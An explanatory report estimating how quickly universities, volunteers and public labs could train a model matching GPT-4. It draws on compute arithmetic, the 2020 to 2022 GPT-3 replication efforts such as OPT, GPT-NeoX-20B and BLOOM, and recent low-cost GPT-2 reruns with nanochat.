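# How quickly non-corporate groups could rebuild a GPT-4-class model

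## What would have to be rebuilt, by whom, and from what

GPT-4 is a large language model, a program that answers questions, writes code and solves problems by continuing text. The American company OpenAI released it on 14 March 2023. For the next 352 days, no other model scored higher on the combined index kept by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the computing used for AI models and their capabilities. OpenAI never let anyone download GPT-4, so people used it through the company's servers. If OpenAI's copies disappeared, along with the code and procedures that produced them, outsiders could not restore the model. They could only train another that was about as good, or find one that somebody else had trained.

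How long non-corporate groups would need to rebuild a GPT-4-class model depends on what was lost, who rebuilds it, which chips they can use, and what counts as "about as good" as GPT-4. These assumptions affect the estimate more than any technical detail. Two people who agree on all the facts could answer "an afternoon" and "seventeen years" if they assume different things.

### How a language model is made

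The raw material is text, mostly from the web. Software cuts it into tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. The model is a long chain of multiplications and additions containing billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which start out random. In pretraining, the model receives a stretch of text and predicts the next token. The training software measures the error and adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. After trillions of tokens, the parameters have useful values, and people then usually call them the weights.

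A pretrained model has learned a lot from its training text but follows instructions badly, because it has only learned to continue text. Developers fix this in post-training, where they train the model further on example answers, people's ratings of its answers, or problems whose solutions a program can check. For most models, this stage used only a small share of training compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations that training takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won’t* puts pretraining at about 100 times the compute of post-training until around September 2024, when developers found ways to use much more compute in post-training.

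The finished weights are a file. At the usual two bytes per parameter, *Fermi Estimation for Neural Networks* calculates, a model with a trillion parameters takes up two terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive, though running it would take about 50 of Nvidia's A100 chips to hold it in memory. Anybody with the file and the chips can use the model without training anything. The training pipeline is the code, data preparation, settings and procedures that turn raw text into weights. A developer who loses only the weights has to pay for one more training run, but one who also loses the pipeline has to find a working recipe again, with all the failed attempts that involves.

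Many recent models use a mixture-of-experts design, which contains many parallel blocks of parameters, called "experts", and sends each token through only a few of them. The parameters used for a given token, called active parameters, are a small fraction of the total. Training cost scales with the number of active parameters, while file size scales with the total.

### What is known of GPT-4

*GPT-4 Technical Report* (Achiam et al., 2023) confirms that OpenAI pretrained the model on public and licensed data and then tuned it with human feedback. It does not disclose the model's size and architecture, the hardware, the training compute, the construction of the dataset or the training method. Since nobody outside OpenAI knows GPT-4's design, a group rebuilding it would have to aim to match its abilities instead.

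A group rebuilding the model would not have the licensed data, because the thought experiment leaves only public datasets in place. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card*, which covers a later model, lists public web pages, code and mathematics, along with material from paid partnerships, such as archives and paywalled articles. If GPT-4's mixture was similar, a university or volunteer group would start with somewhat poorer material than OpenAI had.

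Every figure about the training run is an outside estimate. Epoch AI puts the training compute at 2.1e25 FLOP (21 followed by 24 zeros), based on the likely hardware and duration. *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025) puts the duration at 90 to 100 days. Both numbers are uncertain. Epoch's table of models labels the compute figure "Likely", meaning that the true value could be ten times higher or lower. *Estimation*, Epoch's account of its methods, instead uses GPT-4 as the example of the next, less certain class, "Speculative", with a margin of about 31 times, because the estimate rests on second-hand reports. The 2.1e25 figure is still the best available and is widely used.

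### What disappears

In the first scenario, the one-lab removal, OpenAI's GPT-4 is gone and everything else remains. Epoch AI lists many downloadable models above GPT-4's score of 125.8 on its index, including Meta's Llama 3.3 70B (127.5), DeepSeek-V3 from the Chinese company DeepSeek (133.0), and GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026 (152.7). Someone who wants GPT-4's abilities and does not care where they come from can download one of these the same day. Training a new model would also be easier than it was for OpenAI, because the surviving models can be used to write training examples and grade answers. Training a model on the outputs of a stronger one is known as distillation.

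The closed-lab removal takes away the models and pipelines that companies keep private and leaves whatever anyone can download. Nothing changes for someone who only wants to use a model with GPT-4's abilities. A group training its own model loses the best teacher models, but the loss is modest. The strongest private model in the same table, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, scores 161.3, fewer than nine points above GLM-5.2, and both are far beyond GPT-4.

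Groups would have to rebuild a model in the ordinary sense only under full removal, where every model of GPT-4's class or better is gone, including the downloadable ones, but the chips, public data and published methods remain. They would have to train a model without an equal or better one to copy or learn from.

Even in this version, it is unclear exactly which models would be removed. A strict cutoff at 125.8 removes Llama 3.3 70B but leaves its predecessor, Llama 3 70B, which scores 122.5. But Epoch's uncertainty interval for Llama 3 70B runs from 120.4 to 126.5, so it may well be as capable as GPT-4. A group that could start from those weights would have much less to do than one starting from random weights. Anyone who estimates the rebuilding time after a full removal is therefore also deciding, often without saying so, whether models just below the cutoff would still be available.

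### Who rebuilds, and on whose chips

A non-corporate actor is an individual, a volunteer group, a university, a non-profit institute or a public laboratory that trains a model outside a company. Their resources differ, which affects how long a rebuild would take. An individual has savings and perhaps a few chips. Volunteers can pool many machines, but these are in different places and linked by ordinary internet connections. A university has skilled people and a cluster shared by dozens of projects. Non-profit institutes can pay full-time engineers and rent or borrow chips for months. Public laboratories sometimes run supercomputers with thousands of suitable chips, but it is hard to get a long enough turn on them for one project.

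The line between corporate and non-corporate work is less clear in practice than in the definition. Epoch's table credits Tülu 3 70B to the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, and the University of Washington, but they did only the cheap second stage, post-training Meta's Llama 3.1. Meta paid for the pretraining. Under the full removal, groups could not repeat this approach if the underlying Llama model was capable enough to be removed too. The table also lists GLM-4.5 as joint work of Z.ai and Tsinghua University, but a joint project with a company is weak evidence of what the university could do alone.

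Even if the chips remain, most of them belong to companies. Lee calculated in December 2025 that a single Microsoft data centre near Atlanta could do 23 training runs of GPT-4's size in parallel every month. Computing power would not be an obstacle for a public laboratory that could borrow that data centre for one season, but it could be the deciding one for a laboratory limited to the chips it already controls. An estimate of rebuilding time is hard to use unless it specifies which of these it assumes.

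### The yardstick

The target here is the March 2023 version of GPT-4, so showing that a new model equals GPT-4 requires that version's scores. OpenAI replaced it in June 2023 with an update that scores slightly lower on Epoch's index (121.7).

| Measure | What it tests | GPT-4, March 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | multiple-choice questions in 57 school and professional subjects | 86.4% |
| HumanEval | writing short programs that must pass automatic tests | 67.0% |
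| MATH | competition mathematics | 42.5% |
| GPQA | graduate-level science questions, multiple choice | about 36% |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | a combination of more than 50 benchmarks | 125.8 |

The first two scores come from Achiam and colleagues. The GPQA score, on the "Diamond" set of its hardest questions, comes from Epoch AI's *GPT-4 (Mar 2023)*. The MATH score is the least reliable because it comes from an aggregator, Longterm Wiki's *GPT-4*.

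Neither MMLU nor GPQA is a good test on its own. MMLU, with roughly 14,000 questions, is the usual choice, but the best score in Epoch's records is 88%, barely above GPT-4's, so it is little help in distinguishing a model that matches GPT-4 from one that is far better. GPQA has the opposite problem. GPT-4 scored not much above the 25% that guessing earns on its four-option questions, while the best models now reach 97%. A recent small model with good training in step-by-step reasoning could easily beat GPT-4 on GPQA and still know much less about the world. It would count as a successful rebuild if GPQA were the only test, but would fail if the test were MMLU.

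Another problem is that test questions leak into training data, as happened with GPT-4. Achiam and colleagues reported that OpenAI had included part of the training set of GSM8K, a set of school math problems, in the pretraining data, and that questions from the BIG-bench benchmark had got in by accident. OpenAI wrote in its announcement, *GPT-4*, that the model had also seen a minority of the problems in its professional exams during training, though the company believed the results were representative. A rebuilder who scrapes the web in 2026 will pick up far more test material than OpenAI did, because the benchmarks and discussions of them have been online for years.

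Developers can also tune a model to the tests on purpose. Epoch AI sees some evidence that makers of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, do this more aggressively than makers of private ones. Since most non-corporate models are open-weight, the likely error is to conclude too early that one of them has matched GPT-4.

The Epoch Capabilities Index reduces these problems but does not remove them. Epoch AI built it because single benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years. For each benchmark, Epoch fits an S-shaped curve relating a model's general capability to its expected score, and it estimates benchmark difficulty and model capability together. Only differences between index values are meaningful. Epoch fixed the scale by setting Anthropic's 2024 model Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 to 150. When the index launched, five points corresponded roughly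 to a doubling of the length of task a model could complete.

The uncertainty interval for GPT-4's index value of 125.8 runs from 121.4 to 133.4, which is more than two such doublings, so a new model at 124 or 128 has matched GPT-4 as far as anyone can tell. The values also change when Epoch adds data and refits the index. Its separate page for the March 2023 model gives 122, and Epoch AI's *GPT-4 (Jun 2023)* gives 120 for the June version. The 125.8 comes from the table Epoch published in 2026 with data through June, and it can only be compared with other values from that table. An index value deserves more weight than any single test, but many non-corporate models, such as Tülu 3 70B, have none and have to be judged on the four separate benchmarks.

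### From computation to days

Two formulas connect all this to time. The first gives the size of the job:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens

The six is the approximate number of operations per active parameter for each token of training text. Each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust it afterwards takes about four more operations. A model with 200 billion active parameters trained on 17.5 trillion tokens would need 2.1e25 FLOP, which is Epoch's figure for GPT-4. These two inputs are only an illustration, and many other pairs give the same total.

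The second formula turns the job into time:

training time = training compute ÷ (number of chips × peak speed × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of the chips' theoretical speed that a training run achieves. It is typically 30 to 50% for large runs, according to Epoch AI, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other.

An H100, the Nvidia chip that became standard after GPT-4's release, can do about 1e15 operations per second at the precision normally used for training. At 40% utilisation, 1,000 H100s do 4e17 operations per second, so a training run of 2.1e25 operations would take 52.5 million seconds, or about 600 days. That is 14.6 million chip-hours, which would cost about 29 million dollars at a rental price of 2 dollars per chip-hour.

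| H100 chips | Time for 2.1e25 FLOP at 40% utilisation |
|---|---|
| 8 (one server) | about 208 years |
| 100 | about 17 years |
| 1,000 | about 600 days |
| 10,000 | about 60 days |

The cost is 29 million dollars in every row because this idealised arithmetic assumes that adding chips shortens training proportionally. In practice, bigger clusters cost slightly more to use because they break down more often and lose more time to communication. Even so, the table suggests that an actor with enough money but nowhere to rent 10,000 chips at once has a different problem from an actor with a supercomputer but no budget.

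Utilisation matters much less: the run on 1,000 chips takes 810 days at 30% and 486 days at 50%. The uncertainty about GPT-4's training compute is far larger. The same cluster would need 61 days if the true figure was a tenth of Epoch's estimate, or more than 16 years if it was ten times the estimate. However, a rebuilder only has to match GPT-4's scores, not repeat OpenAI's computation, and since 2023 developers have learned to reach those scores with considerably less compute.

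The formula can also be used to estimate compute from hardware and training time. According to unconfirmed reports in 2023, OpenAI used about 25,000 A100s. Over 95 days of training, 2.1e25 FLOP would imply a utilisation of about one third, well within the normal range. This only checks the arithmetic, because Epoch derived its compute figure from hardware and duration.

All of this covers only the final run, which Epoch AI defines as the training that directly produced the released model. The project also needs compute for the smaller experiments, data tests and failed runs that come first. *Report on Frontier Model Training* estimates that GPT-4 cost about half a billion dollars in total, based partly on leaks that OpenAI spent over $400 million on compute and data in 2022. That total is about 17 times the cost in the example above. The comparison is rough because OpenAI's spending that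 year also paid for other work, and the $2 price is for newer and faster chips. But the gap is wide enough that a group that budgets for one perfect run has probably budgeted too little. The group would have to repeat less of the other spending if other people have since worked out and published much of what OpenAI learned by trial and error.

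## Rebuilding GPT-3, 2020 to 2022

Outsiders have tried before to rebuild an OpenAI model that they could not download. In May 2020, OpenAI published a paper on GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens. The company sold access through its own servers and kept the weights and training code private. For anyone who wanted their own copy, this came close to the full removal, since there was no equal or better model to download. Rebuilding GPT-3 was still easier than rebuilding GPT-4 would be. OpenAI's paper gave GPT-3's architecture and training settings, which the company later withheld for GPT-4. Training GPT-3 also took much less compute, about 3.1e23 FLOP, or roughly one seventieth of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4.

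The most detailed account is *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, which Ben Cottier wrote in 2022 as a fellow at the research organisation Rethink Priorities. He spent about 500 hours on it and interviewed or wrote to about 30 experts. He counted a model as a replication of GPT-3 if it started from random weights, had an identical architecture and scored within 2% of GPT-3 on the same benchmarks. He admitted that the 2% threshold was somewhat arbitrary, and it later caused him problems. He used a looser label, "GPT-3-like", for any text-predicting model that uses all its parameters for every token and took at least 1e23 FLOP to train.

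### Seven months or twenty-three

DeepMind, a London laboratory owned by Google's parent company, trained the first model better than GPT-3. It finished training the model, Gopher, in December 2020, seven months after the GPT-3 paper, and kept it private for another year. DeepMind had begun scaling up its language models before that paper appeared, so the whole effort took longer than seven months. Google's own researchers took about 18 months to surpass GPT-3 with a model called PaLM. They could probably have afforded one like it in 2020, and Cottier thinks they were slow because they did not yet see how useful such models were.

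These companies wanted something better than GPT-3, or at least different. Meta was the first developer that set out to copy GPT-3 and claimed success. It published OPT-175B in May 2022, about 23 months after the original. Meta had finished training the model in January, 78 days after starting the project, so the work began around October 2021, nearly a year and a half after GPT-3 came out. The 23 months therefore mostly reflect how long it took for a company with enough money to decide to do this. In a removal scenario, people would presumably start at once, so the 78 days are a better guide to what a company like Meta could do.

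No non-corporate group is known to have rebuilt GPT-3 alone. Cottier surveyed every candidate he could find up to September 2022 and counted 13 GPT-3-like models, including GPT-3 itself. According to Rethink Priorities, he was 85% confident that all of the publicly known ones came from AI companies with more than $10 million in capital, or from such companies working with universities or state bodies. Secret government projects could be an exception, though he knew of none.

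### What the copy cost

| | GPT-3 | OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|
| Compute cost of the final run | $12 million (5 to 33) | $1.7 million (1.5 to 2.3) |
| Compute cost of the whole project | $49 million (15 to 130) | $6 million (4 to 10) |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |
| Project duration | 92 days | 78 days |

The ranges in brackets are Cottier's 90% intervals, and these are estimates, not figures from the companies' books. The project costs are especially soft. He got them by multiplying the final run by about three, with a range of two to five, on the basis of his own intuition and one expert's opinion. (The results come out somewhat above three times, probably because he multiplied whole ranges and not single numbers.)

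The final run became about seven times cheaper in two years, and Meta got most of that saving by waiting. OpenAI had trained GPT-3 on Nvidia's V100 chips. Meta used the next generation, the A100, which had 2.5 times the peak speed and cost about the same to rent. Meta also reported 47% utilisation, against 21% for GPT-3. Together, the faster chips and higher utilisation gave Meta 5.6 times as much computation per dollar. This comparison is approximate because developers don't all measure utilisation in the same way.

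*Open-source Language Models* (Huang, 2023) lists 992 A100s and 4.3e23 FLOP for OPT-175B. At 47% utilisation, those chips would need about 34 days. More than half of the 78-day run must have gone into something other than smooth training. Meta published a 114-page logbook of the hardware faults, sudden jumps in the training error and changes of settings. Anyone estimating rebuild time from chip arithmetic alone should probably at least double the result, even for an experienced corporate team.

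### The replication that probably was not one

Cottier counted OPT-175B as a successful replication of GPT-3 because its accuracy was on average about 2% lower, right at his limit, over the 14 benchmarks for which he had both scores. After he published, people who worked with these models objected that OPT was far worse in use than its scores suggested. Cottier agreed, and replied that he probably would not class it as a success if he were starting again. In January 2023 he added a note to the study judging both OPT and BLOOM, the largest volunteer project of the period, "very likely" to be significantly less capable than GPT-3 overall.

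If OPT fails the test, nobody had publicly completed an explicit replication by the end of the study, and 23 months is a minimum. OPT had as many parameters as GPT-3 and, on Huang's figure, more training compute, so its shortfall must come from things the formula leaves out, presumably data quality and trouble during training. For the same reasons, a group that reproduces GPT-4's 2.1e25 FLOP exactly could end up with a worse model, and might not notice if it only looked at benchmarks.

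### EleutherAI's GPT-NeoX-20B

EleutherAI is a collective of independent researchers who came together online to replicate GPT-3. They started the code for their main attempt in December 2020, finished training GPT-NeoX-20B on 25 January 2022 and released it in February. The work took about 14 months and produced a model with 20 billion parameters, roughly a ninth of GPT-3's size, which performed significantly worse than GPT-3.

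The cloud company CoreWeave provided the computing hardware for free, and EleutherAI spent essentially no money of its own. The amount of compute is less clear because the study gives two figures for the final run, 5.0e22 and 9.3e22 FLOP. (One page also describes the higher figure as about three times GPT-3's compute, when it is about a third.) At six operations per parameter per token, the lower figure corresponds to about 420 billion tokens and the higher one to 775 billion. The lower figure seems more plausible because Cottier thought EleutherAI had yet to collect a dataset of about a trillion tokens. Either way, the volunteers had between a sixth and a third of GPT-3's compute.

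EleutherAI's team does not seem to have lacked skill. Sid Black did most of the work, and Stella Biderman, the next largest contributor, did less than half as much. Most of the others worked far less than full-time. Still, the team reached 38% utilisation, well above what OpenAI reported for GPT-3, and spent only about a third of its compute on preliminary work. Biderman attributed this to their experience training several models of 1 to 6 billion parameters, but also said they "probably got a bit lucky" after so little testing. Black told Cottier that compute held the team back more than talent did. Cottier inferred, with 65% confidence, that EleutherAI could have replicated GPT-3 by February 2022 if somebody had given it enough chips. He also noted that people tend to underestimate such a job until they have done it.

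Another problem for volunteers is that they save on salaries, while compute is the much larger expense. For an average GPT-3-like project, Rethink Priorities estimates salaries at about $1.7 million and compute at 16 times as much, with a range of 3 to 81 times. Collecting the raw training text would have cost about $660,000. EleutherAI built its own dataset, the Pile, with no funding, and Meta later used parts of it to train OPT-175B. Unpaid work could produce a dataset that a large company wanted to use, but it could not supply the thousands of chips needed for training.

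### BLOOM: volunteers on a public supercomputer

The BigScience Workshop, an open collaboration with no legal form of its own, came closer to solving that problem. In July 2022 it completed BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model covering 46 human languages and 13 programming languages. Three parties made this possible through very different contributions.

The French state supplied the computing through its research agencies GENCI and CNRS, which granted time on a national supercomputer. Cottier values that time at $3.4 million and Huang at about $5 million. The final run used 384 A100s for three and a half months, close to a million chip-hours. Hugging Face, an American AI company that had raised about $40 million in 2021, started the collaboration and seems to have supplied much of the core engineering. Its engineer Stas Bekman, apparently the lead contributor, recalled that the engineering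 group probably had three core members, with a few dozen more people working on modelling. The volunteers, over 1,200 researchers in 30 working groups, assembled the data and wrote papers, and a handful of full-time people kept the project running.

This took about a year and a half. A working-group leader told Huang that the project's size had slowed it, because no one felt it was theirs and the organisers could not make anybody do anything. The supercomputer's operators also upgraded its hardware partway through, which split the available compute between two kinds of chip that the team could not use together. Little public guidance was available on training at this scale, so the team ran many experiments before settling on a design.

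Lack of compute cannot explain why BLOOM fell short. Huang lists only 1.8e23 FLOP, but that would mean its 384 A100s averaged 16% utilisation over three and a half months, which is suspiciously low. At a more usual 30 to 50%, the run would have used between 3.3e23 and 5.5e23 FLOP, at least as much as GPT-3's. Different aims may explain some of the weakness, since BigScience wanted a multilingual model with carefully sourced data, while GPT-3 was strongest in English.

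The gap between 78 days at Meta and 14 to 18 months at EleutherAI and BigScience is probably the most useful evidence in this history for estimating what non-corporate groups could do. It somewhat exaggerates the difference between corporate and non-corporate groups, because BigScience also built a dataset and trained many people, and EleutherAI had to write code that Meta could partly take ready-made. Still, a volunteer project seems to need about a year on top of its computing time unless someone pays a small team to work on it full-time.

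A group at Tsinghua University in Beijing did better, using a company's chips. Cottier thought its model, GLM-130B, was probably better than GPT-3, although he had spent only about two hours on the assessment. The developers, who chose which comparisons to highlight, reported scores one percentage point above GPT-3's on MMLU and about nine points above on a reduced version of BIG-bench. The Chinese start-up Zhipu.AI (now Z.ai) offered the group computing time on 26 April 2022. Training began on 6 May on 96 servers with eight A100s each, and the model was announced on 4 August, 100 days after the offer. The group had evidently done much of its preparation before the offer, but this is still the best evidence from the period that academics could work as fast as a company once they had a company's hardware.

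### How skill substitutes for money

Cottier also built a small model of how a team's ability affects what it has to spend. In words, it is

project cost = final-run FLOP × rental price per FLOP × overhead × discount ÷ utilisation

Overhead is the whole project's compute divided by the final run's. The discount is the share of the full rental price that a group pays. It is 1 for hourly rental, 0.63 with a one-year commitment on Google Cloud and, he assumes, 0.3 for a group that owns its chips. In 2022 Google Cloud charged $2.93 an hour for an A100. At that price, GPT-3's 3.14e23 FLOP would have cost about $820,000 if the chips had run at their theoretical peak and nothing had gone wrong.

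A team with $1 million for the whole project would have needed 50% utilisation, an overhead of only 2 and its own chips, for a total cost of about $980,000. Cottier knew of only one developer, Google, that had reached 50%. With $10 million, a team could have managed with 30% utilisation, an overhead of 5 and rented chips, at a cost of about $8.6 million. He thought four people with two years of experience between them in training models of a billion parameters or more could do this. In his summary, he rounded the smaller budget up to $2 million and said only a leading laboratory could work with it. He was 70% confident in the overall picture.

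EleutherAI's record suggests that Cottier may have drawn the line between leading laboratories and everyone else too sharply. Its overhead was about 1.5 and its utilisation 38%. With those values and a one-year rental discount, rebuilding GPT-3 would cost about $2 million. Cottier estimated that only the top three to seven laboratories could have succeeded on that budget. The comparison is too favourable to EleutherAI, because a model of 175 billion parameters has to be spread over many more chips than one of 20 billion and is harder to train efficiently. But it fits with Black's view that the volunteers lacked chips rather than ability.

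Huang found that non-profit and volunteer laboratories struggle to keep experienced staff because companies can pay them so much more. So the groups that most need to rebuild cheaply tend to lose the people whose skill makes that possible.

The formula also gives a rough estimate of what rebuilding GPT-4 would have cost the same four-person team. If only the amount of computation changes, to 2.1e25 FLOP, the project costs about $575 million at 2022 prices. With H100s at $2 an hour, it costs about $195 million. Both estimates assume that the team repeats OpenAI's computation in full. The formula doesn't account for how long the project would take.

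### The Chinchilla calculation

Much of GPT-3's compute turned out to be unnecessary. In March 2022 DeepMind researchers published new scaling laws, which are formulas for predicting how well a model will do from its size and the amount of its training text. They tested them with a model called Chinchilla. Their formula for the model's average prediction error, known as the loss, is

loss = 1.69 + 406.4 ÷ N^0.34 + 410.7 ÷ D^0.28

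where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The constant is the error that remains however large the model and the dataset become. The other two terms are the error from having too few parameters and from having too little text.

For GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, the terms for size and text are about 0.06 and 0.25, and the loss is 2.0025. Most of the avoidable error came from too little text, because OpenAI had built a very large model and stopped training it early. Cottier found that a model with 15 billion parameters trained on 1.17 trillion tokens would reach the same loss with the least compute, 1.05e23 FLOP, or about a third of what OpenAI used. He estimated that such a run would cost $290,000 on the developer's own hardware, or $960,000 on rented chips at full price.

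A model of 15 billion parameters is also much easier to handle, because it is split over fewer chips. It is smaller than GPT-NeoX-20B, and its training compute is only slightly above the higher estimate for EleutherAI's run and about twice the lower one. So the volunteers had perhaps half or more of the compute they needed. They lacked a trillion tokens of text and a result that DeepMind published two months after they had finished. Groups that start later can use discoveries of this kind from the beginning, and later estimates suggest that such discoveries have reduced the compute needed for a given level of ability by well over a factor of three.

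One weakness of the calculation is that two models with the same loss can perform quite differently on actual tasks. OPT shows why a single number is not enough to call two models equal. Cottier found some support for the calculation in AlexaTM 20B, an Amazon model of about the recommended size that beat GPT-3 on some benchmarks, but he had not compared the two more broadly.

### What published code would have saved

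A group that has the recipe for a model but not the training code has to write the code itself. Cottier estimates that if OpenAI had published its training code for GPT-3, EleutherAI would have finished GPT-NeoX-20B about two months sooner (range one to six months) and Meta would have finished OPT-175B two weeks sooner (range one to six weeks). He based this on the 14 months of work visible in EleutherAI's code repository and the 11 weeks in Meta's logbook. The savings are similar as a share of each project, roughly a seventh for EleutherAI and a little under a fifth for Meta, but a similar share amounts to more calendar time for a group working part-time.

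Both groups already had substantial help. Nvidia had published Megatron-LM, software for splitting the training of one model across thousands of chips. *Drivers of large language model diffusion*, another part of the same study, describes it as a significant part of the code behind OPT-175B, GPT-NeoX-20B and BLOOM. The estimates cover what GPT-3's own code would have added to this help. Black found Megatron-LM fast but frustrating to use and extend.

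EleutherAI copied its training settings from the GPT-3 paper, and Cottier's guesses for the time this saved range from two weeks to a month. He thinks published settings generally save about 8% of the compute needed for a replication. The lack of a ready-made dataset delayed EleutherAI by about four weeks. These are all informed guesses with wide ranges, but more chips would have made a much larger difference than any of these factors. Missing code and settings seem to delay a competent group by weeks or months, while a lack of compute can stop it altogether.

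### A forecast that can be checked

In late 2022 Cottier used the Chinchilla calculation to forecast how many new developers would train GPT-3-like models by August 2024. About ten had done so in the first two years. With the cost down by two thirds, he expected about 100 more if talent were no obstacle, and 20 after accounting for the shortage of talent.

In April 2024, Epoch AI counted 81 models with confirmed training compute above 1e23 FLOP, the same threshold, and another 86 that might have passed it but lacked confirmed details. There are fewer new developers than models, because the count includes several models from each of some large companies, some models older than the forecast, and a few that do not process language. A hundred new developers therefore looks too high, at least on the confirmed cases, while 20 looks about right and may have been low. So talent, or something else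 besides the price of the final run, did hold people back.

Most of the newcomers were companies, including some that did not specialize in AI. The financial-data company Bloomberg trained a 50-billion-parameter model in 2023 on 569 billion tokens, using about 1.7e23 FLOP. A public laboratory, the Technology Innovation Institute, released Falcon-40B the same year, three years after OpenAI's paper, with funding from the government of Abu Dhabi. The model had 40 billion parameters and was trained on a trillion tokens, which comes to 2.4e23 FLOP, more than twice what Cottier had calculated for matching GPT-3.

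## Rebuilding GPT-2 alone: what one person can train

One person has rebuilt GPT-2, GPT-3's predecessor, several times and published what each attempt cost. OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 and later released its weights, so nobody has to retrain it to use it. But the public weights make it a good target for rebuilding, because a rebuilder can run the same tests on the original and the copy. The largest version has 1.5 billion parameters, less than a hundredth as many as GPT-3.

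That person is Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later directed AI work at Tesla. Since 2024 he has published two small programs for training language models, llm.c and then nanochat, which he runs on one machine with eight Nvidia chips. He now judges the models with CORE, an average of 22 benchmarks, each rescaled so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect result scores 1.

| Date | Project | Hardware | Hours | Price | CORE |
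|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | OpenAI's original | 32 TPU v3 units | 168 | $43,000 | 0.2565 |
| July 2024 | llm.c | 8 H100s | 24 | $672 | none (judged on another test) |
| October 2025 | nanochat | 8 H100s | 12 | about $290 | slightly above GPT-2 |
| 29 January 2026 | nanochat | 8 H100s | 3.04 | $73 | 0.2585 |
| 4 March 2026 | nanochat | 8 H100s | 2.02 | about $48 | 0.2571 |
| 14 March 2026 | nanochat | 8 H100s | 1.65 | about $40 | 0.2626 |

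Karpathy (2026), in *Beating GPT-2 for &lt;&lt;$100*, calculates the 2019 price from 32 of Google's TPU v3 units running for 168 hours at $8 an hour each. The llm.c machine cost $28 an hour, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former Tesla AI Director reproduces GPT-2 in 24 hours for only $672*. The other prices in the table are for nanochat and use Karpathy's suggested rate of $24 an hour, as reported by the programmer Simon Willison (2025). RepoPilot, a site that summarises code repositories, dates the latest known record to 14 March 2026, and *Nanochat*, a programmer's guide to the code, gives its score. All the prices are for renting the hardware for one successful run. Karpathy may not have paid them himself, since he thanks the cloud company Lambda for the computing.

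The records beat GPT-2 by very little. The latest is only 0.006 higher on CORE, which is less than the run-to-run variation of about 0.0165 that Julian Minder reports in *nanochat-d26 ClimbMix base model (973M)*. Minder's own model, trained with a version of nanochat in August 2026, scored 0.2485, slightly below GPT-2. Anyone who repeats the recipe may therefore have to run it twice or train a little longer to match GPT-2. At $40 a run, the extra training hardly matters, but it would add a lot to the cost at GPT-4's scale.

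### How fast the price fell, and why

The price of training GPT-2 fell 589-fold between February 2019 and January 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year, which is also Karpathy's figure. With the March record included, the drop is almost 1,100-fold, or 2.7-fold a year.

The price of training GPT-2 fell 64-fold in the five and a half years before the llm.c run, a factor of about 2.2 a year, and then 17-fold in the following 20 months, a factor of more than 5 a year. The two periods are not strictly comparable, because Karpathy judged llm.c on a single sentence-completion test, and Best of AI's *Let's reproduce GPT-2 (1.6B)* (2024) notes that he did not consider his evaluations comprehensive. The chips were H100s throughout the second period, so new hardware cannot explain the acceleration. The price probably fell faster because people had begun competing to lower it.

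By a rough calculation, a dollar bought about six times as much peak computing in January 2026 as in 2019. Google advertised a TPU v3 unit with about 4.2e14 operations per second at $8 an hour, and an H100 does about 1e15 for $3 an hour. The remaining 93-fold saving came from needing less peak computing. Per year, this works out at about 1.3 times from chips and 1.9 times from everything else, including training methods, better text and higher utilisation.

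METR (2026), a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, cites two analyses of GPT-2 training that put the yearly gain per operation at 1.6 to 1.7 times. Over seven years, that compounds to a factor of 27 to 41. If those estimates are right, text and utilisation account for most of the remaining factor of two to three and a half. Better text alone can make a visible difference. The nanochat record fell from 2.76 to 2.02 hours when Karpathy and a contributor switched to ClimbMix, a filtered collection of web pages from Nvidia. The next two records apparently came from an automated search for better settings.

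Many of nanochat's improvements came from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, as quickly as possible on eight H100s. METR counted 77 records by 36 contributors, who cut the time from 45 minutes in May 2024 to 1.43 minutes in March 2026. Techniques taken directly from papers or software libraries gave a 6.7-fold speedup, adaptations of existing work a 3-fold one, and new inventions a 1.6-fold one. Most of the speedup therefore came from updating an old design with techniques that researchers elsewhere had already worked out, a gain that a rebuilder can get only once.

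The rental price also leaves out the contestants' time. In a later analysis of the contest, METR (2026) estimates that each further 1% improvement costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour, although a whole record run uses less than a dollar of chip time. If every 1% step of the 31-fold speedup had cost that much, the total would exceed $850,000, but the early steps were surely easier, so the real figure is lower. One person can rebuild GPT-2 for $40 today largely because dozens of others did this work and published it.

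### What a thousand dollars buys

One person can train a model on a gaming card instead of renting chips, but training is slow. *nanochat d24 base champion* took about 465 hours, or 19 days, to train on a single Nvidia RTX 4070 and reached a CORE score of 0.1514, well short of GPT-2's.

Hugo Vergnes got much further in 2026 by spending $998. He trained a model with 3.8 billion parameters on 65 billion tokens, which took 43 hours on eight B200s, the generation of Nvidia chips after the H100. The model scores 0.384 on CORE, so far above GPT-2's 0.2565 that run-to-run variation can't explain the difference. It cost about one forty-third of what GPT-2 had cost in 2019. The compute formula gives

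6 × 3.8 billion parameters × 65 billion tokens ≈ 1.5e21 FLOP

Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, 2.1e25 FLOP, is about 14,000 times as much. The gap is slightly larger if the model contains big look-up tables like nanochat's, which add parameters but almost no arithmetic. If only the amount of computation changed, a GPT-4-sized run would cost Vergnes about $14 million, about half the price in the earlier H100 example, and take his eight chips 70 years.

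CORE cannot show how far such a model is from GPT-4 in ability, because Karpathy uses it for models that have only been through pretraining, and OpenAI has never released GPT-4 in that form. Karpathy's description of nanochat models in Fortune (2025) is more informative. He compares them to "very young children" and says that a $1,000 version can solve simple maths and coding problems and take multiple-choice tests.

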